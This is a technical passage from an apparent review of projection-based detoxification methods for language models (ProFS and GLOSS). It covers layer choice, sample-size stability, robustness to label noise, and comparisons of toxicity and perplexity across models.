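| | 22 | single letters such as "B", "C" and "S" |
| | 23 | "and", "the", "a" |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0 | "selected", "message", word fragments |
| | 7 | profanity, "kidding", "stuff" |
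| | 12 | "ratified", "municip", "internation" |
| | 21 | profanity, "kinda", "gotta" |
| | 22 | profanity |
| | 27 | "Conference", "Broadcasting", "Historic" |

The lists for the bottom layers have nothing to do with toxicity, which fits the account that higher layers represent more of a text's meaning. On that account, toxicity should still be visible in the last layers, but the lists for their leading directions contain letters, stop words or formal vocabulary. The last layers may mainly adjust the scores of particular next tokens, and common words and word beginnings matter for that in almost any text.

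Layer 3 of GPT-2 medium is near the bottom but has an offensive list, whereas layer 12 of Qwen3-0.6B is near the middle and has none. A rule such as "edit the upper half" is therefore only a rough guide to where the SVD finds toxicity.

The lists of top tokens can mislead, especially in the lower layers, where the output embedding matrix is a less reliable guide. The formal words at layers 12 and 27 of Qwen3-0.6B could also be the opposite end of the contrast that has "kinda" and profanity at layer 21. Listing the bottom tokens as well as the top ones would show whether they are.

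### What editing the last layers may cost

ProFS edits GPT-2 medium through its last layer, including the two layers where *Projecting Out the Malice* found letters and stop words. If ProFS removes similar directions there, it interferes with some of the most common tokens in ordinary text. This could explain part of the rise in perplexity for the 15–24 range, but neither paper tests it.

There are reasons to doubt it. Centring should protect stop words in ProFS. The ProFS directions in the last layers may also differ from those in *Projecting Out the Malice*, because that paper extracts its directions from MLP outputs. Uppaal and colleagues list top tokens only for layers 14 and 16.

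The evidence from Qwen3-8B is mixed. ProFS apparently did not edit the model's last eight layers, and the model lost little fluency. But its perplexity still rose by 18 percent, about as much as in Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma2-9B, where the edit included the last layer.

A direct test would be to edit only layers 15 to 22 of GPT-2 medium and compare the result with editing layers 15 to 24. If perplexity fell and toxicity stayed about the same, the last two layers would not be worth editing.

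### Why early edits can increase toxicity

The direction removed from an early layer may reflect the words on which the texts happen to break off rather than toxicity, because in the lowest layers the last token's vector still depends mostly on the token itself. Such a direction would change with the sample of pairs. This is consistent with the standard deviation of 9.61 for layers 1 to 10, the largest for any range in the test.

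This explains why the edit damages the model, but not why the damaged model is more abusive, since gibberish tends to get low toxicity scores. The lower layers may partly counteract toxic material from the prompt. The filter removes both ends of an axis, so if an MLP block writes mainly towards the non-toxic end, the edit removes this counteracting effect.

The value vectors listed in *Projecting Out the Malice* offer slight support for this. In GPT-2 medium, the three examples of strongly non-toxic vectors are in layers 7, 10 and 11, while the toxic examples are in layers 12, 18 and 19. But none of the non-toxic examples is in the lowest four layers, where most of the harm seems to originate. The pattern is different in Qwen3-0.6B, where two of the three toxic examples are in layer 6 and all the non-toxic ones are in layers 20 and 22.

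To help separate these explanations, one could remove two random directions from each of layers 1 to 10 as a control and measure toxicity again. If toxicity rose just as much, general damage would be enough to explain the result. If it hardly changed, the directions that ProFS removed must have had a more specific role.

*Projecting Out the Malice* tested GLOSS, a method first described in *GloSS over Toxicity* (2025), on Qwen3-14B with edits starting at different layers. Starting in the early layers greatly reduced toxicity but severely worsened perplexity. Starting anywhere from layer 8 to layer 16 still reduced toxicity well and harmed perplexity less. Results for the 4B and 8B models were similar, and starting too late left more toxicity in place.

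These edits continue into the upper layers, so the closest comparison in GPT-2 medium is the edit of all 24 layers, which left toxicity slightly above its original level. The results may differ because GLOSS selects directions that promote offensive words and removes those everywhere, whereas ProFS removes whichever directions rank first at each layer. If so, removing the directions that ProFS finds in the early layers raises toxicity, but removing other directions from those layers need not. However, the models also differ, and perplexity rose so much that the low toxicity scores may partly reflect broken text.

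### How the effects of single layers combine

Uppaal and colleagues also measured how much each layer contributes to the edit. They edited GPT-2 medium from layer 11 up to a layer $L$, raised $L$ one layer at a time to 24, and tracked the tokens whose probabilities changed most. Toxic tokens became less likely and frequent tokens more likely. Each additional layer strengthened the effect, and the later layers contributed more.

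Token probabilities add up to one, so any probability the toxic tokens lose has to go to other tokens, and frequent tokens would naturally gain some of it. Their gain therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the edit promotes them.

These are the measurements in which the effects of single layers nearly added up. If $r_{11:L}(t)$ is the change in the probability of token $t$ after editing layers 11 to $L$ together, and $r_j(t)$ is the change after editing only layer $j$, then

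$$r_{11:L}(t)\approx\sum_{j=11}^{L}r_j(t).$$

Uppaal and colleagues saw the same pattern with DPO when they copied layers from a DPO-trained model into the original one, although DPO's effect was less concentrated in the later layers.

If the effects of editing individual layers add up, choosing which layers to edit could take far fewer tests. A 24-layer model has 300 possible ranges of consecutive layers but only 24 single layers, so a developer could measure each layer on its own, combine the most useful ones and test only a few combinations. The chosen layers need not be consecutive, because the filter works on each weight matrix separately.

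However, the developer needs the edits' effects on toxicity and perplexity to add up, not only their effects on the probabilities of a few tokens. The five ranges allow a rough check that includes the lower layers. Adding the toxicity changes for layers 1–10 and 15–24 to the original score gives $48.0+26.6-21.2=53.4$. The measured score for layers 1–24 is 49.8, and the edits to layers 11 to 14, which the sum leaves out, could account for the difference. Applying both proportional increases to the original perplexity gives about 42, compared with a measured 46.25. Both estimates are reasonably close, given how much the early-layer results vary between runs.

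A comparison with DPO's gradients also points to the later layers. The gradient $G$ at the first training step determines how DPO would begin to change a value matrix. Uppaal and colleagues calculated how much of it lies in the toxic subspace:

$$\frac{\lVert P_\ell\,G\rVert_F}{\lVert G\rVert_F},$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. For a random matrix and two directions out of 1,024, this ratio would be about $\sqrt{2/1024}\approx 0.04$. The measured ratios were substantially higher than the random baseline and increased in the later layers, which Uppaal and colleagues consider a further reason to edit only those. The result shows that DPO would change many of the same directions. It doesn't show that they represent only toxicity, because both methods learn from the same kind of pairs and could pick up the same differences in tone.

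### The ranges used so far

Uppaal and colleagues give two sets of ranges for their models, one in the main text and one in an appendix:

| Model | Total layers | Main text | Appendix |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 24 | 11–24 | 15–24 |
| GPT-J 6B | 28 | 11–28 | 10–28 |
| Mistral 7B, Mistral-SFT, OPT 6.7B | 32 | 15–32 | 20–32 |

The appendix is evidently right about which layers were edited for the headline result on GPT-2 medium, because the toxicity score, the perplexity and both standard deviations exactly match those for layers 15–24 in the layer test. This makes the appendix the better guide for the other models too, but the paper has no layer test for them to confirm this.

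*Projecting Out the Malice* lists these ranges for its own experiments:

| Model | Total layers | ProFS | GLOSS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 36 | 15–36 | 12–36 |
| Qwen3-8B | 36 | 10–28 | 6–28 |
| Qwen3-14B | 40 | 25–48 | 16–48 |
| GPT-J 6B | 28 | 10–28 | 8–28 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | 15–32 | 15–32 |
| Gemma2-9B | 42 | 20–42 | 20–42 |

The upper limit of 48 for Qwen3-14B should presumably be 40. GLOSS starts editing at an earlier layer than ProFS in four of the models and at the same layer in the other two, which fits the idea that GLOSS's directions are safer to remove from lower layers.

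The starting layer isn't a fixed fraction of the model's depth. ProFS leaves the bottom 25 to 60 percent of layers unedited, depending on the model, and even the two Qwen3 models with 36 layers start at different layers. Copying the range from a model of similar size is therefore risky.

### Choosing a range for a new model

A sensible first step is to run the SVD at every layer and list the tokens at both ends of each direction that the edit would remove. Repeating this with a different sample of pairs helps identify layers where the result is mostly noise. The developer can then start by editing the layers whose directions consistently promote offensive words, and leave out the lowest layers and any top layers where letters or stop words dominate.

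The lists only narrow the search, because a direction with an offensive list can still carry something the model needs. The next step is to edit several candidate layer ranges and measure toxicity and perplexity for each. The upper limit is worth varying as well as the starting layer, since the published edits nearly always continue to the top layer.

The choice of layers should depend on both perplexity and toxicity. In GPT-2 medium, perplexity alone would favour layers 5 to 15, but editing those layers leaves toxicity almost unchanged. An edit chosen only for low toxicity could break the model, as the version without centring does. A practical rule is to limit the rise in perplexity and choose the range with the lowest toxicity within that limit. Among the five tested ranges, a 5 percent limit would lead to layers 10 to 20, and a 10 percent limit to layers 15 to 24. The final toxicity score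 should then come from prompts that were not used to choose the range.

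## How stable is the subspace estimated from a few hundred pairs?

In GPT-2 medium, 500 pairs seem to be enough for a stable estimate. A new sample of 500 gives nearly the same directions, and doubling the number of pairs hardly changes the toxicity score. With 50 pairs or fewer, the result depends much more on which pairs are in the sample. GLOSS seems to need a few hundred pairs on larger models. These results only show the effect of random sampling, so pairs written or collected in another way might give a different subspace.

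### What the error bound guarantees

In the factor model, the centred difference matrix is a toxic part plus noise:

$$T_\ell=F(B^*)^{\top}+G.$$

Row $i$ of $F$ lists how much of each toxic direction pair $i$ contains, the columns of $B^*$ are the toxic directions after centring, and $G$ is the noise. The SVD works on the sum, so the noise tilts the directions it returns. Uppaal and colleagues limit the size of this tilt with the inequality

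$$\lVert P_\ell-P_{B^*}\rVert_{\text{op}}\le\frac{C_k\,\lVert G\rVert_{\text{op}}}{\sigma_k\!\left(F(B^*)^{\top}\right)},$$

where $P_{B^*}$ projects onto the true centred toxic subspace and $C_k$ is a constant. The operator norm, $\lVert\cdot\rVert_{\text{op}}$, is a matrix's largest singular value. If both subspaces have $k$ dimensions, the left side is the sine of the largest angle between them. It is 0 if they coincide and 1 if some direction in one is at right angles to all of the other. The denominator, $\sigma_k$, is the $k$-th singular value of the toxic part, which measures the strength of the weakest toxic direction.

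The inequality comes from Chandler Davis and William Kahan's 1970 theorem about eigenvectors and Per-Åke Wedin's 1972 counterpart for singular vectors. Both theorems require a gap that involves the eigenvalues or singular values of the noisy matrix. In *A useful variant of the Davis–Kahan theorem for statisticians* (2014), Yu, Wang and Samworth proved a version whose gap condition involves only the noise-free matrix. If that matrix has exactly $k$ nonzero singular values, the gap is $\sigma_k$.

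The $k$ toxic directions don't need different strengths for the edit to be stable. If two are about equally strong, their singular vectors can rotate within the plane they span, so each vector's top tokens may change from sample to sample. The projection depends only on the plane, so the edit stays nearly the same.

If $k$ is smaller than the number of toxic directions, the gap $\sigma_k-\sigma_{k+1}$ can be tiny. At layer 16 of GPT-2 medium, the first three singular vectors look toxic, but the edit removes only two. If the second and third have similar singular values, whether the edit removes one, the other, or a mixture could depend on the sample of pairs.

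A developer can't use the bound to calculate how many pairs to collect, because its constant is unspecified. Uppaal and colleagues argue that the error should shrink as either the number of pairs $N$ or the hidden size $D$ grows. For one direction and independent noise, they estimate the bound's numerator as about $\sqrt N+\sqrt D$ and assume that the denominator grows like $\sqrt{ND}$. That assumption requires the length of the toxic shift to grow in proportion to $\sqrt D$. If the shift has the same length in a larger model, the extra dimensions only add noise.

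The bound is also pessimistic for this purpose. *Rate-Optimal Perturbation Bounds for Singular Subspaces with Applications to High-Dimensional Statistics* (2016) points out that Wedin's theorem gives a single bound for the left and right singular subspaces. The right singular vectors are the toxic directions, and the left ones give the amount of each direction in each pair. ProFS uses only the directions, which can become very accurate with many pairs even though the amount in any one pair remains uncertain.

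### How many pairs it takes to find one direction

The question has a more exact answer in a simple case with one toxic direction and independent noise of standard deviation 1 in every entry of the difference matrix. Suppose each pair shifts by $b$ units along the toxic direction. With $b=3$, the shift is three times the typical noise in a single entry. But each difference is a row of 1,024 entries in GPT-2 medium, so its noise has a length of about 32. Toxicity therefore accounts for less than 1 percent of the squared length of each difference.

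Let $\beta=N/D$ and $x^2=b^2N/D$. For large matrices, the squared cosine between the true direction and the leading right singular vector approaches

$$\cos^2\theta=1-\frac{\beta+x^2}{x^2(x^2+1)}=\frac{b^4N-D}{b^2(b^2N+D)}$$

when $x^2>\sqrt\beta$, and zero otherwise. This is a special case of a general formula that Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi (2011), in *The singular values and vectors of low rank perturbations*, derived for many kinds of noise. The formulas of Gavish and Donoho (2014), in *Optimal Shrinkage of Singular Values*, imply the same threshold.

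The squared cosine is also the share of a purely toxic vector's squared length that the edit removes. For $D=1{,}024$, the formula gives these values for a weak and a strong toxic shift:

| Pairs | Weak shift, $b=3$ | Strong shift, $b=9$ |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 0.27 |
| 10 | 0 | 0.43 |
| 20 | 0.06 | 0.61 |
| 50 | 0.23 | 0.80 |
| 100 | 0.41 | 0.89 |
| 500 | 0.79 | 0.98 |
| 1,000 | 0.89 | 0.99 |

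With the weak shift, an edit estimated from 500 pairs would remove 79 percent of the toxic direction's squared length, but one estimated from 50 pairs would remove only 23 percent. With five pairs, the leading singular vector would be almost entirely noise, and removing it would leave the toxic direction intact.

The inequality from the previous section is much looser than the exact formula. Even if its constant were 1, it would only bound the sine of the angle by 0.81 at 500 pairs, where the exact formula gives 0.46. At 50 pairs the bound would be 1.84, which is uninformative because a sine can't exceed 1.

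The threshold $x^2=\sqrt\beta$ corresponds to $N=D/b^4$, or about 13 pairs for $b=3$. Because of the fourth power, a direction with half the shift needs 16 times as many pairs, about 200, before the SVD can begin to detect it. Even with 500 pairs, the squared cosine between the estimated and true directions would be only 0.31. A few hundred pairs could therefore be more than enough for the main toxic direction but too few for a weaker one in the same layer. *OptShrink* (2013) defines the "effective rank" as the number of singular values that can be distinguished from noise, which can be lower than the true rank of the signal.

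The same arithmetic applies to layers that express toxicity weakly. *Projecting Out the Malice* describes the differences in these layers as mostly noise. If a layer's signal is half as strong, doubling the number of pairs won't make up for it.

### How real embeddings differ from this model

The noise in real embedding differences isn't equal and independent across entries. Much of it comes from mismatched topics and final words, which probably affect some directions far more than others. This can help the SVD, because the other directions contain less noise and a weak toxic shift may be easier to find there. It can also hurt, because a strong topic direction may rank above the toxic one.

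Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi allow for uneven noise, and their threshold depends on the distribution of the noise's singular values. But their result requires the signal's direction to be roughly random relative to the noise. This isn't guaranteed in a language model, where the directions that express toxicity may also be the ones that vary with tone or subject.

The pairs also differ in how toxic they are. In that case $b$ in the formula is the root mean square of the shifts, so a few extremely toxic pairs can contribute most of the signal, and a small sample may miss them. The formula is exact only in the limit of large matrices, so its values for five or ten pairs are rough guides.

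### Toxicity scores with fewer pairs

Uppaal and colleagues tested ProFS and DPO on GPT-2 medium with different numbers of pairs. They repeated each test three times with new random samples, and the numbers in brackets are standard deviations. The "Share" column compares each drop in toxicity with the drop ProFS achieved with 500 pairs.

| Pairs | DPO toxicity | ProFS toxicity | Share | ProFS perplexity |
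|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 48.00 | 48.00 | – | 29.70 |
| 5 | 47.85 (4.15) | 40.68 (4.07) | 35% | 31.19 |
| 10 | 47.72 (4.09) | 42.57 (6.82) | 26% | 31.20 |
| 20 | 47.52 (3.97) | 38.65 (4.67) | 44% | 31.95 |
| 50 | 47.38 (3.25) | 30.64 (3.48) | 82% | 31.37 |
| 100 | 46.12 (2.68) | 28.62 (3.33) | 92% | 32.37 |
| 500 | 37.61 (1.03) | 26.83 (0.89) | 100% | 32.50 |
| 1,000 | 37.61 (0.54) | 26.62 (0.66) | 101% | 32.26 |

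On average, ProFS achieves most of its effect with 50 pairs, whereas DPO needs several hundred to achieve much. The spread also matters, because a developer makes one edit from one sample. With ten pairs, toxicity scores within one standard deviation of the mean range from about 36 to 49, so an unlucky sample could produce an edit that does nothing. With 500 pairs, the range is about 26 to 28.

Small samples also reduce toxicity less for a given rise in perplexity. With five pairs, ProFS raises perplexity about half as much as it does with 500, but reduces toxicity only about a third as much. One would expect this if some of the removed directions were noise, since removing them can harm the model without making it less toxic.

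GPT-2's toxic signal seems to be stronger than the weak shift in the calculation. If toxicity fell in proportion to the share of the toxic direction that the edit removes, 50 pairs would produce 29 percent of the full effect under the weak shift and 82 percent under the strong shift. The observed effect is also 82 percent. The strong shift comes close at 100 pairs too, with 91 percent predicted and 92 percent observed, but it overestimates the effect at 10 and 20 pairs. The comparison is crude, because the edit removes two directions from each of ten layers and the toxicity score need not fall in proportion. Still, it suggests that the first toxic direction is fairly easy to find in this model.

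*Projecting Out the Malice* reports the corresponding toxicity scores for GLOSS on six larger models:

| Model | Unedited | 50 pairs | 100 pairs | 500 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 47.1 | 44.6 | 39.3 | 26.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 45.2 | 42.8 | 38.4 | 25.3 |
| Qwen3-14B | 46.9 | 40.8 | 36.6 | 21.4 |
| GPT-J 6B | 45.3 | 41.7 | 40.4 | 28.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 42.7 | 39.1 | 38.4 | 24.5 |
| Gemma2-9B | 42.4 | 40.1 | 35.7 | 22.8 |

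With 50 pairs, GLOSS reduces toxicity by only 12 to 24 percent as much as it does with 500, far below the 82 percent for ProFS on GPT-2 medium. The number of pairs needed varies between models. With 200, Qwen3-14B scores 22.1, close to its final level, while Qwen3-8B scores 32.6. Adding pairs beyond 500 helps little, and Qwen3-8B scores 25.1 with 1,000 pairs and 25.0 with 2,000.

The perplexity results also suggest that the 50-pair edits remove mostly noise. In Qwen3-8B, GLOSS raises perplexity from 10.60 to 13.20 with 50 pairs but only to 11.38 with 500, and the 500-pair edit reduces toxicity more. The 50-pair edit resembles the random control described earlier, which left toxicity at 46.2 and raised perplexity to 13.83.

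It isn't clear why GLOSS needs more pairs than ProFS did. One possible reason is that its models are larger. If the toxic shift stays at $b=3$ but the hidden size grows from 1,024 to 4,096, the threshold rises from about 13 pairs to about 51. Another possible reason is that GLOSS takes its vectors from the MLP outputs and may subtract the average difference, which would remove part of the toxic signal. Running ProFS on one of the larger models with 50, 100 and 200 pairs would help distinguish these explanations. Uppaal and colleagues varied the sample size only for GPT-2 medium, so their claim that 50 pairs are enough may not hold for larger models.

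### Overlap between repeated estimates

Toxicity scores measure stability indirectly, since two different subspaces could lower the score by the same amount. Uppaal and colleagues therefore also compared the subspaces themselves. They took the projection matrix from one sample of 500 pairs as a control, $P_c$, and calculated its overlap with the matrix $P$ from another sample:

$$\frac{\lVert P\,P_c\rVert_F}{\lVert P_c\rVert_F}=\sqrt{\frac{c_1^2+\dots+c_k^2}{k}}.$$

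Here $c_1,\dots,c_k$ are the cosines of the principal angles between the two subspaces. The first angle is the smallest between any direction in one subspace and any direction in the other. Each later angle is the smallest between directions orthogonal to those already chosen. The score is 1 for identical subspaces and about $\sqrt{2/1024}\approx0.04$ for two random planes in 1,024 dimensions.

Uppaal and colleagues report that the subspaces estimated from a sample of 50 pairs and another of 500 both overlap very highly with the control, while a random matrix has almost no overlap with it. This supports the idea that GPT-2's toxic signal is strong. In the one-direction model, the errors in two independent estimates are nearly at right angles, so the cosine between the estimates is about the product of their cosines with the true direction. For the weak shift, the overlap is 0.79 between two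 samples of 500, but only 0.43 between a sample of 50 and one of 500. For the strong shift, the values are 0.98 and 0.88.

An overlap far above the random matrix's level does not show that the estimated subspace is stable. If two planes share one direction and their other directions are orthogonal, the overlap is $\sqrt{1/2}\approx0.71$, about 16 times the random level, even though one of the two estimated directions has changed completely. A score of 0.71 could also mean that both directions have turned by 45 degrees. As the rank increases, the measure becomes less sensitive to a change in one direction. With $k=10$, two estimates that share nine directions but have orthogonal tenth directions still score 0.95.

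Reporting the cosines separately would avoid this problem. If the columns of $V_1$ and $V_2$ are the singular vectors from two samples, the cosines are the singular values of the small matrix $V_1^{\top}V_2$. A developer can split the pairs into two halves and compute these cosines for every layer without generating any text. A cosine near zero means at least one direction estimated from one half is nearly orthogonal to the subspace estimated from the other, so the developer should lower $k$, collect more pairs or leave that layer unedited. Since each half has fewer pairs than the final edit will use, the test slightly understates how stable the edit will be.

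The token lists suggest that later directions are less stable. Across two samples of 500 pairs, the top tokens for the first direction at layer 14 of GPT-2 medium are nearly the same swear words. The top tokens for the fourth change from words like "nation", "continent" and "empire" to "religions", "ideologies" and "philosophies". Both lists sound political or abstract, but they could represent different directions. An edit with $k=10$ would remove such directions.

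Estimates from different samples can agree and still be wrong, because Uppaal and colleagues drew every sample from the pairs that Lee and colleagues generated. A difference in tone that runs through the whole collection would distort every estimate in the same way.

One way to test whether the subspace depends on the source of the pairs would be to build one subspace from these pairs and another from a different source, such as human-written comments paired with politely reworded versions, and measure the angles between them. The tests on a second set of prompts show only that one edit can work on different prompts. Uppaal and colleagues edited Mistral 7B with two sources of pairs, the generated toxic pairs and HH-Golden, but did not compare the two subspaces. That comparison would be hard to interpret because HH-Golden covers more than toxicity.

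### What happens when the labels are swapped

People often disagree about which texts are toxic, so preference data can contain mistakes. Uppaal and colleagues simulated this by swapping the toxic and non-toxic labels in some of the 500 pairs:

| Pairs swapped | DPO toxicity | ProFS toxicity | ProFS perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 37.61 | 26.83 | 32.50 |
| 10% | 42.08 | 26.50 | 32.19 |
| 20% | 44.61 | 26.71 | 32.14 |
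| 30% | 45.84 | 26.81 | 32.06 |
| 40% | 47.98 | 27.31 | 31.97 |
| 50% | 51.40 | 28.15 | 31.96 |

With half of the labels swapped, DPO left the model slightly more toxic than the original, whose toxicity score was 48.00. ProFS worked almost as well as it did without the swaps.

The explanation is simple. Let $t_i$ be the difference for pair $i$, written as a column, so that $t_i^{\top}$ is row $i$ of the difference matrix. Swapping the labels changes $t_i$ to $-t_i$. The right singular vectors of a matrix are the eigenvectors of its transpose times itself, and

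$$(T_\ell^0)^{\top}T_\ell^0=\sum_{i=1}^{N}t_it_i^{\top},\qquad(-t_i)(-t_i)^{\top}=t_it_i^{\top}.$$

Swapping any number of pairs leaves every term in the sum unchanged, and multiplying by a fixed centring matrix on both sides doesn't change this. Uppaal and colleagues conclude that the method is invariant to label noise.

The proof has a gap because the centring matrix depends on $\mu$, the average of the embeddings labelled non-toxic. Swapping labels puts toxic embeddings into that average and shifts it towards them, so the matrix changes too.

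If the labels of the first two pairs in the earlier worked example are swapped, the vectors labeled non-toxic are $(13,2,1)$, $(13,3,-1)$, $(10,0,2)$ and $(10,0,-2)$. Their average is $(11.5,1.25,0)$ instead of $(10,0,0)$. Projecting the differences off this new $\mu$ leaves the direction $(-0.11,0.99,0)$, about 6 degrees from the true toxic axis. The edit then changes the value vector $(4,3,1)$ to about $(4.28,0.46,1)$, so roughly 15 percent of its toxic component remains.

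In GPT-2 medium the tilt should be small, because the average toxic and non-toxic embeddings point in almost the same direction. The results fit this. With 50 percent of the pairs swapped, toxicity is 1.3 points higher and perplexity slightly lower, as expected if the edit protected a little toxicity along with the frequent tokens. But the increase in toxicity is no larger than the usual variation between runs.

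Calculating $\mu$ from all the texts, whatever their labels, would make the method exactly invariant. But $\mu$ would then always contain some toxicity, which in the example tilts the direction by 6 degrees even when every label is correct.

The proof may not apply to GLOSS either. If its "mean-centering" means subtracting the average difference, the estimated subspace depends on the signs of the rows. Random swaps could then help, because the toxic shifts would cancel in the average, so subtracting it would no longer remove them.

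Uppaal and colleagues also tested other methods under label noise, but less fairly, because they reversed each method completely, which is a more severe test than swapping half of the pairs. For DExperts, they exchanged the toxic and non-toxic helper models, and toxicity rose from 13.87 to 88. For Toxification Reversal, they exchanged the two prompts that define the toxic direction, and toxicity rose from 27.94 to 54.86.

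### The cost of ignoring which text is toxic

A simpler estimate of the toxic direction is the average difference between toxic and non-toxic texts. In the one-direction model, if every pair has the same shift and the correct label, this average has a squared cosine with the true direction of roughly

$$\frac{b^2N}{b^2N+D}.$$

For $b=3$, the average's squared cosine is 0.81 with 500 pairs and 0.31 with 50, slightly better than the SVD's 0.79 and 0.23, because the average uses the labels. With 20 percent of the labels swapped, its squared cosine at 500 pairs falls to about 0.61, and with half of them swapped the toxic shifts cancel. The SVD is a little less accurate with clean labels but much more robust to swapped ones. It can also find several directions, whereas an average gives only one.

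This comparison bears on Uppaal and colleagues' description of ProFS as a "denoised" version of a single DPO step. In a simplified model with one linear layer, they show that the first DPO gradient averages one term per pair, and that each term contains the toxic directions, the shared component, context and noise. They argue that DPO needs many pairs to average out the noise, while the SVD extracts the toxic directions more directly. They support this by showing that more of the actual gradient lies in the toxic subspace as the sample grows from 8 to 32 and 128 pairs. The analogy helps explain why swapped labels hurt DPO, since terms with opposite signs cancel in an average. It explains less well why ProFS needs fewer pairs, because averaging isn't inherently worse than the SVD when the labels are correct. The derivation also covers only the first of many training steps, and it places the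 toxic directions on the input side of the weight matrix, whereas ProFS filters the output side.

### What the method learns from a pair

ProFS finds the directions in which the two texts of a pair differ. It uses the toxicity labels only to calculate $\mu$, so someone who swapped every label to make a model more abusive would get nearly the same detoxified model. But the method also can't detect when the pairs contrast the wrong thing. Given pairs of formal and informal texts, it would remove the directions that separate formal from informal texts.

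A method that tolerates swapped labels may also still be sensitive to other mistakes in the data. A swapped pair still contains one toxic and one non-toxic text, so it contributes as much signal as a correct pair. Real annotation errors often produce pairs in which neither text is toxic, like the one about netball associations, or in which both are. These pairs add noise but little or no toxic contrast. In the calculation with $b=3$ and 500 pairs, replacing half of the pairs with ones like these would lower the squared cosine from 0.79 to 0.62. For developers, the order of the two texts in each pair therefore matters less than whether one is clearly more toxic than the other.

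## Is there a better way to find the subspace?

GLOSS lowers toxicity at least as much as ProFS and damages the model less, but much of its advantage seems to come from a list of bad words rather than from sharing one subspace across layers. Singh and colleagues find toxic directions from gradients instead of text pairs. Their method works in the larger models they tested, but it alters a much bigger part of the space. Research on image models and gender bias suggests another improvement, specifying directions that the edit must not change.

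### How GLOSS builds one subspace

GLOSS starts much like ProFS, by taking the leading right singular vectors of a centred difference matrix at each layer. These vectors are only candidates. The method multiplies each candidate $v$ by the output embedding matrix, lists the $m$ tokens with the highest scores, and calculates

$$\text{score}(v)=\frac{|\mathcal T_v\cap\mathcal B|}{m},$$

where $\mathcal T_v$ is the set of top tokens and $\mathcal B$ is a list of bad words from Gehman and colleagues. A direction with 5 listed words among its top 20 tokens scores 0.25.

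GLOSS pools the candidates from all layers and keeps those that score more than $\alpha$ standard deviations above the mean. It then runs a principal component analysis (PCA) on these and keeps enough components to explain a chosen share of the variance. These components define one matrix $P$, and GLOSS multiplies the MLP value matrix of every edited layer by $I-P$.

The threshold is relative, so whether a candidate passes depends on the other candidates' scores. By the one-sided version of Chebyshev's inequality, at most $1/(1+\alpha^2)$ of the candidates can pass. *Projecting Out the Malice* lists thresholds of 1.0 and 2.0, which are presumably values of $\alpha$, since a score can't exceed 1. With $\alpha=2$, at most a fifth of the candidates can pass. If a quarter of them were equally toxic and the rest harmless, the filter would reject every candidate, including the toxic ones.

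If the SVD returns a toxic direction with its sign flipped, that direction gets a score near zero. Scoring both $v$ and $-v$ and using the higher score would fix this.

The other problem is that PCA normally subtracts the average of its inputs. The filter keeps directions whose top words are offensive, so these directions tend to point the same way. Suppose it keeps $(0.98,0.20)$ and $(0.98,-0.20)$. Subtracting their average leaves $(0,0.20)$ and $(0,-0.20)$, so PCA would return the vertical axis and miss the horizontal direction they share. An SVD without the subtraction would rank the horizontal axis first. The paper doesn't say whether its PCA subtracts the average, so the SVD is the safer choice.

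### Do the layers share a toxic subspace?

Some sharing across layers is likely because every block adds to the same residual stream. If a direction raises the scores of swear words when layer 14 writes it, it has the same direct effect when layer 20 writes it.

*Projecting Out the Malice* tests this by moving a direction between layers. The researchers ran 1,000 non-toxic sentences from WikiText-2 through each of two small models and averaged the activations at each layer. To these averages they added a toxic direction from a middle layer, multiplied by 100. The direction came from layer 14 in GPT-2 medium and layer 20 in Qwen3-0.6B. At the bottom of GPT-2, the highest-ranked tokens changed from fragments and names such as "Citiz" and "Levy" to mostly obscenities. At the top, obscenities replaced words like "the" and "and". The same happened in Qwen3-0.6B.

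This is weaker evidence than it looks. If $x_\ell$ is the average activation at layer $\ell$ and $d$ is the toxic direction, the score of token $w$ after the shift is

$$e_w\cdot(x_\ell+100\,d)=e_w\cdot x_\ell+100\,e_w\cdot d.$$

The last term is the same at every layer. The top tokens of $d$ are swear words, so adding enough of $d$ will put them at the top of any list. The test could therefore succeed even if the bottom layer never wrote along $d$. A more informative test would add $d$ at different layers while the model generates text and measure the toxicity of the result.

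The similarity between directions from different layers is better evidence. The leading directions at layers 13 and 14 of GPT-2 medium are nearly the same, as are those at layers 20 and 21 of Qwen3-0.6B, although other directions that also look toxic differ. *GloSS over Toxicity*, the first version of the work, ranked GPT-2's leading directions by their bad-word scores. The top five, from layers 14, 15, 18, 20 and 21, were all nearly parallel.

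Choosing directions that promote the same words makes them more likely to be similar, but two random directions in 1,024 dimensions typically have an absolute cosine similarity of only about 0.03. GPT-2 therefore probably has a profanity direction that many of its middle and upper layers share. The comparison covers only one direction per layer, so it doesn't show that the layers share a whole subspace.

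### GLOSS compared with ProFS

*Projecting Out the Malice* gives these toxicity scores on RealToxicityPrompts. The last column is for a version of GLOSS that skips the word list and runs PCA on all the candidates.

| Model | ProFS | GLOSS | GLOSS without the word list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 27.7 | 26.2 | 28.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 31.7 | 25.3 | 29.8 |
| Qwen3-14B | 22.7 | 21.4 | 24.8 |
| GPT-J 6B | 37.4 | 28.3 | 30.4 |
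| Llama-3.1-8B | 29.6 | 24.5 | 30.5 |
| Gemma2-9B | 23.1 | 22.8 | 26.7 |

GLOSS clearly leads in GPT-J, Qwen3-8B and Llama. In the other three models the gap is 1.5 points or less, which could be chance. The paper doesn't report how much the scores vary between samples of pairs, but Uppaal and colleagues found standard deviations of about 1 to 2 points for ProFS. GLOSS also edited more layers than ProFS in four of the models, so only the comparisons on Llama and Gemma isolate the choice of directions.

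The two methods differ more consistently in their side effects. Perplexity was lower with GLOSS than with ProFS in all six models, and the text was less repetitive. In Gemma, where the two methods reduced toxicity almost equally, the fluency score was 4.94 with GLOSS and 4.22 with ProFS, compared with 5.40 for the unedited model. In Llama, it was 5.17 with GLOSS and 4.24 with ProFS.

On the second set of prompts, from PolygloToxicityPrompts, GLOSS scored 13.4 and ProFS scored 38.8 in Qwen3-8B. In the other models, GLOSS was only 2 to 5 points better.

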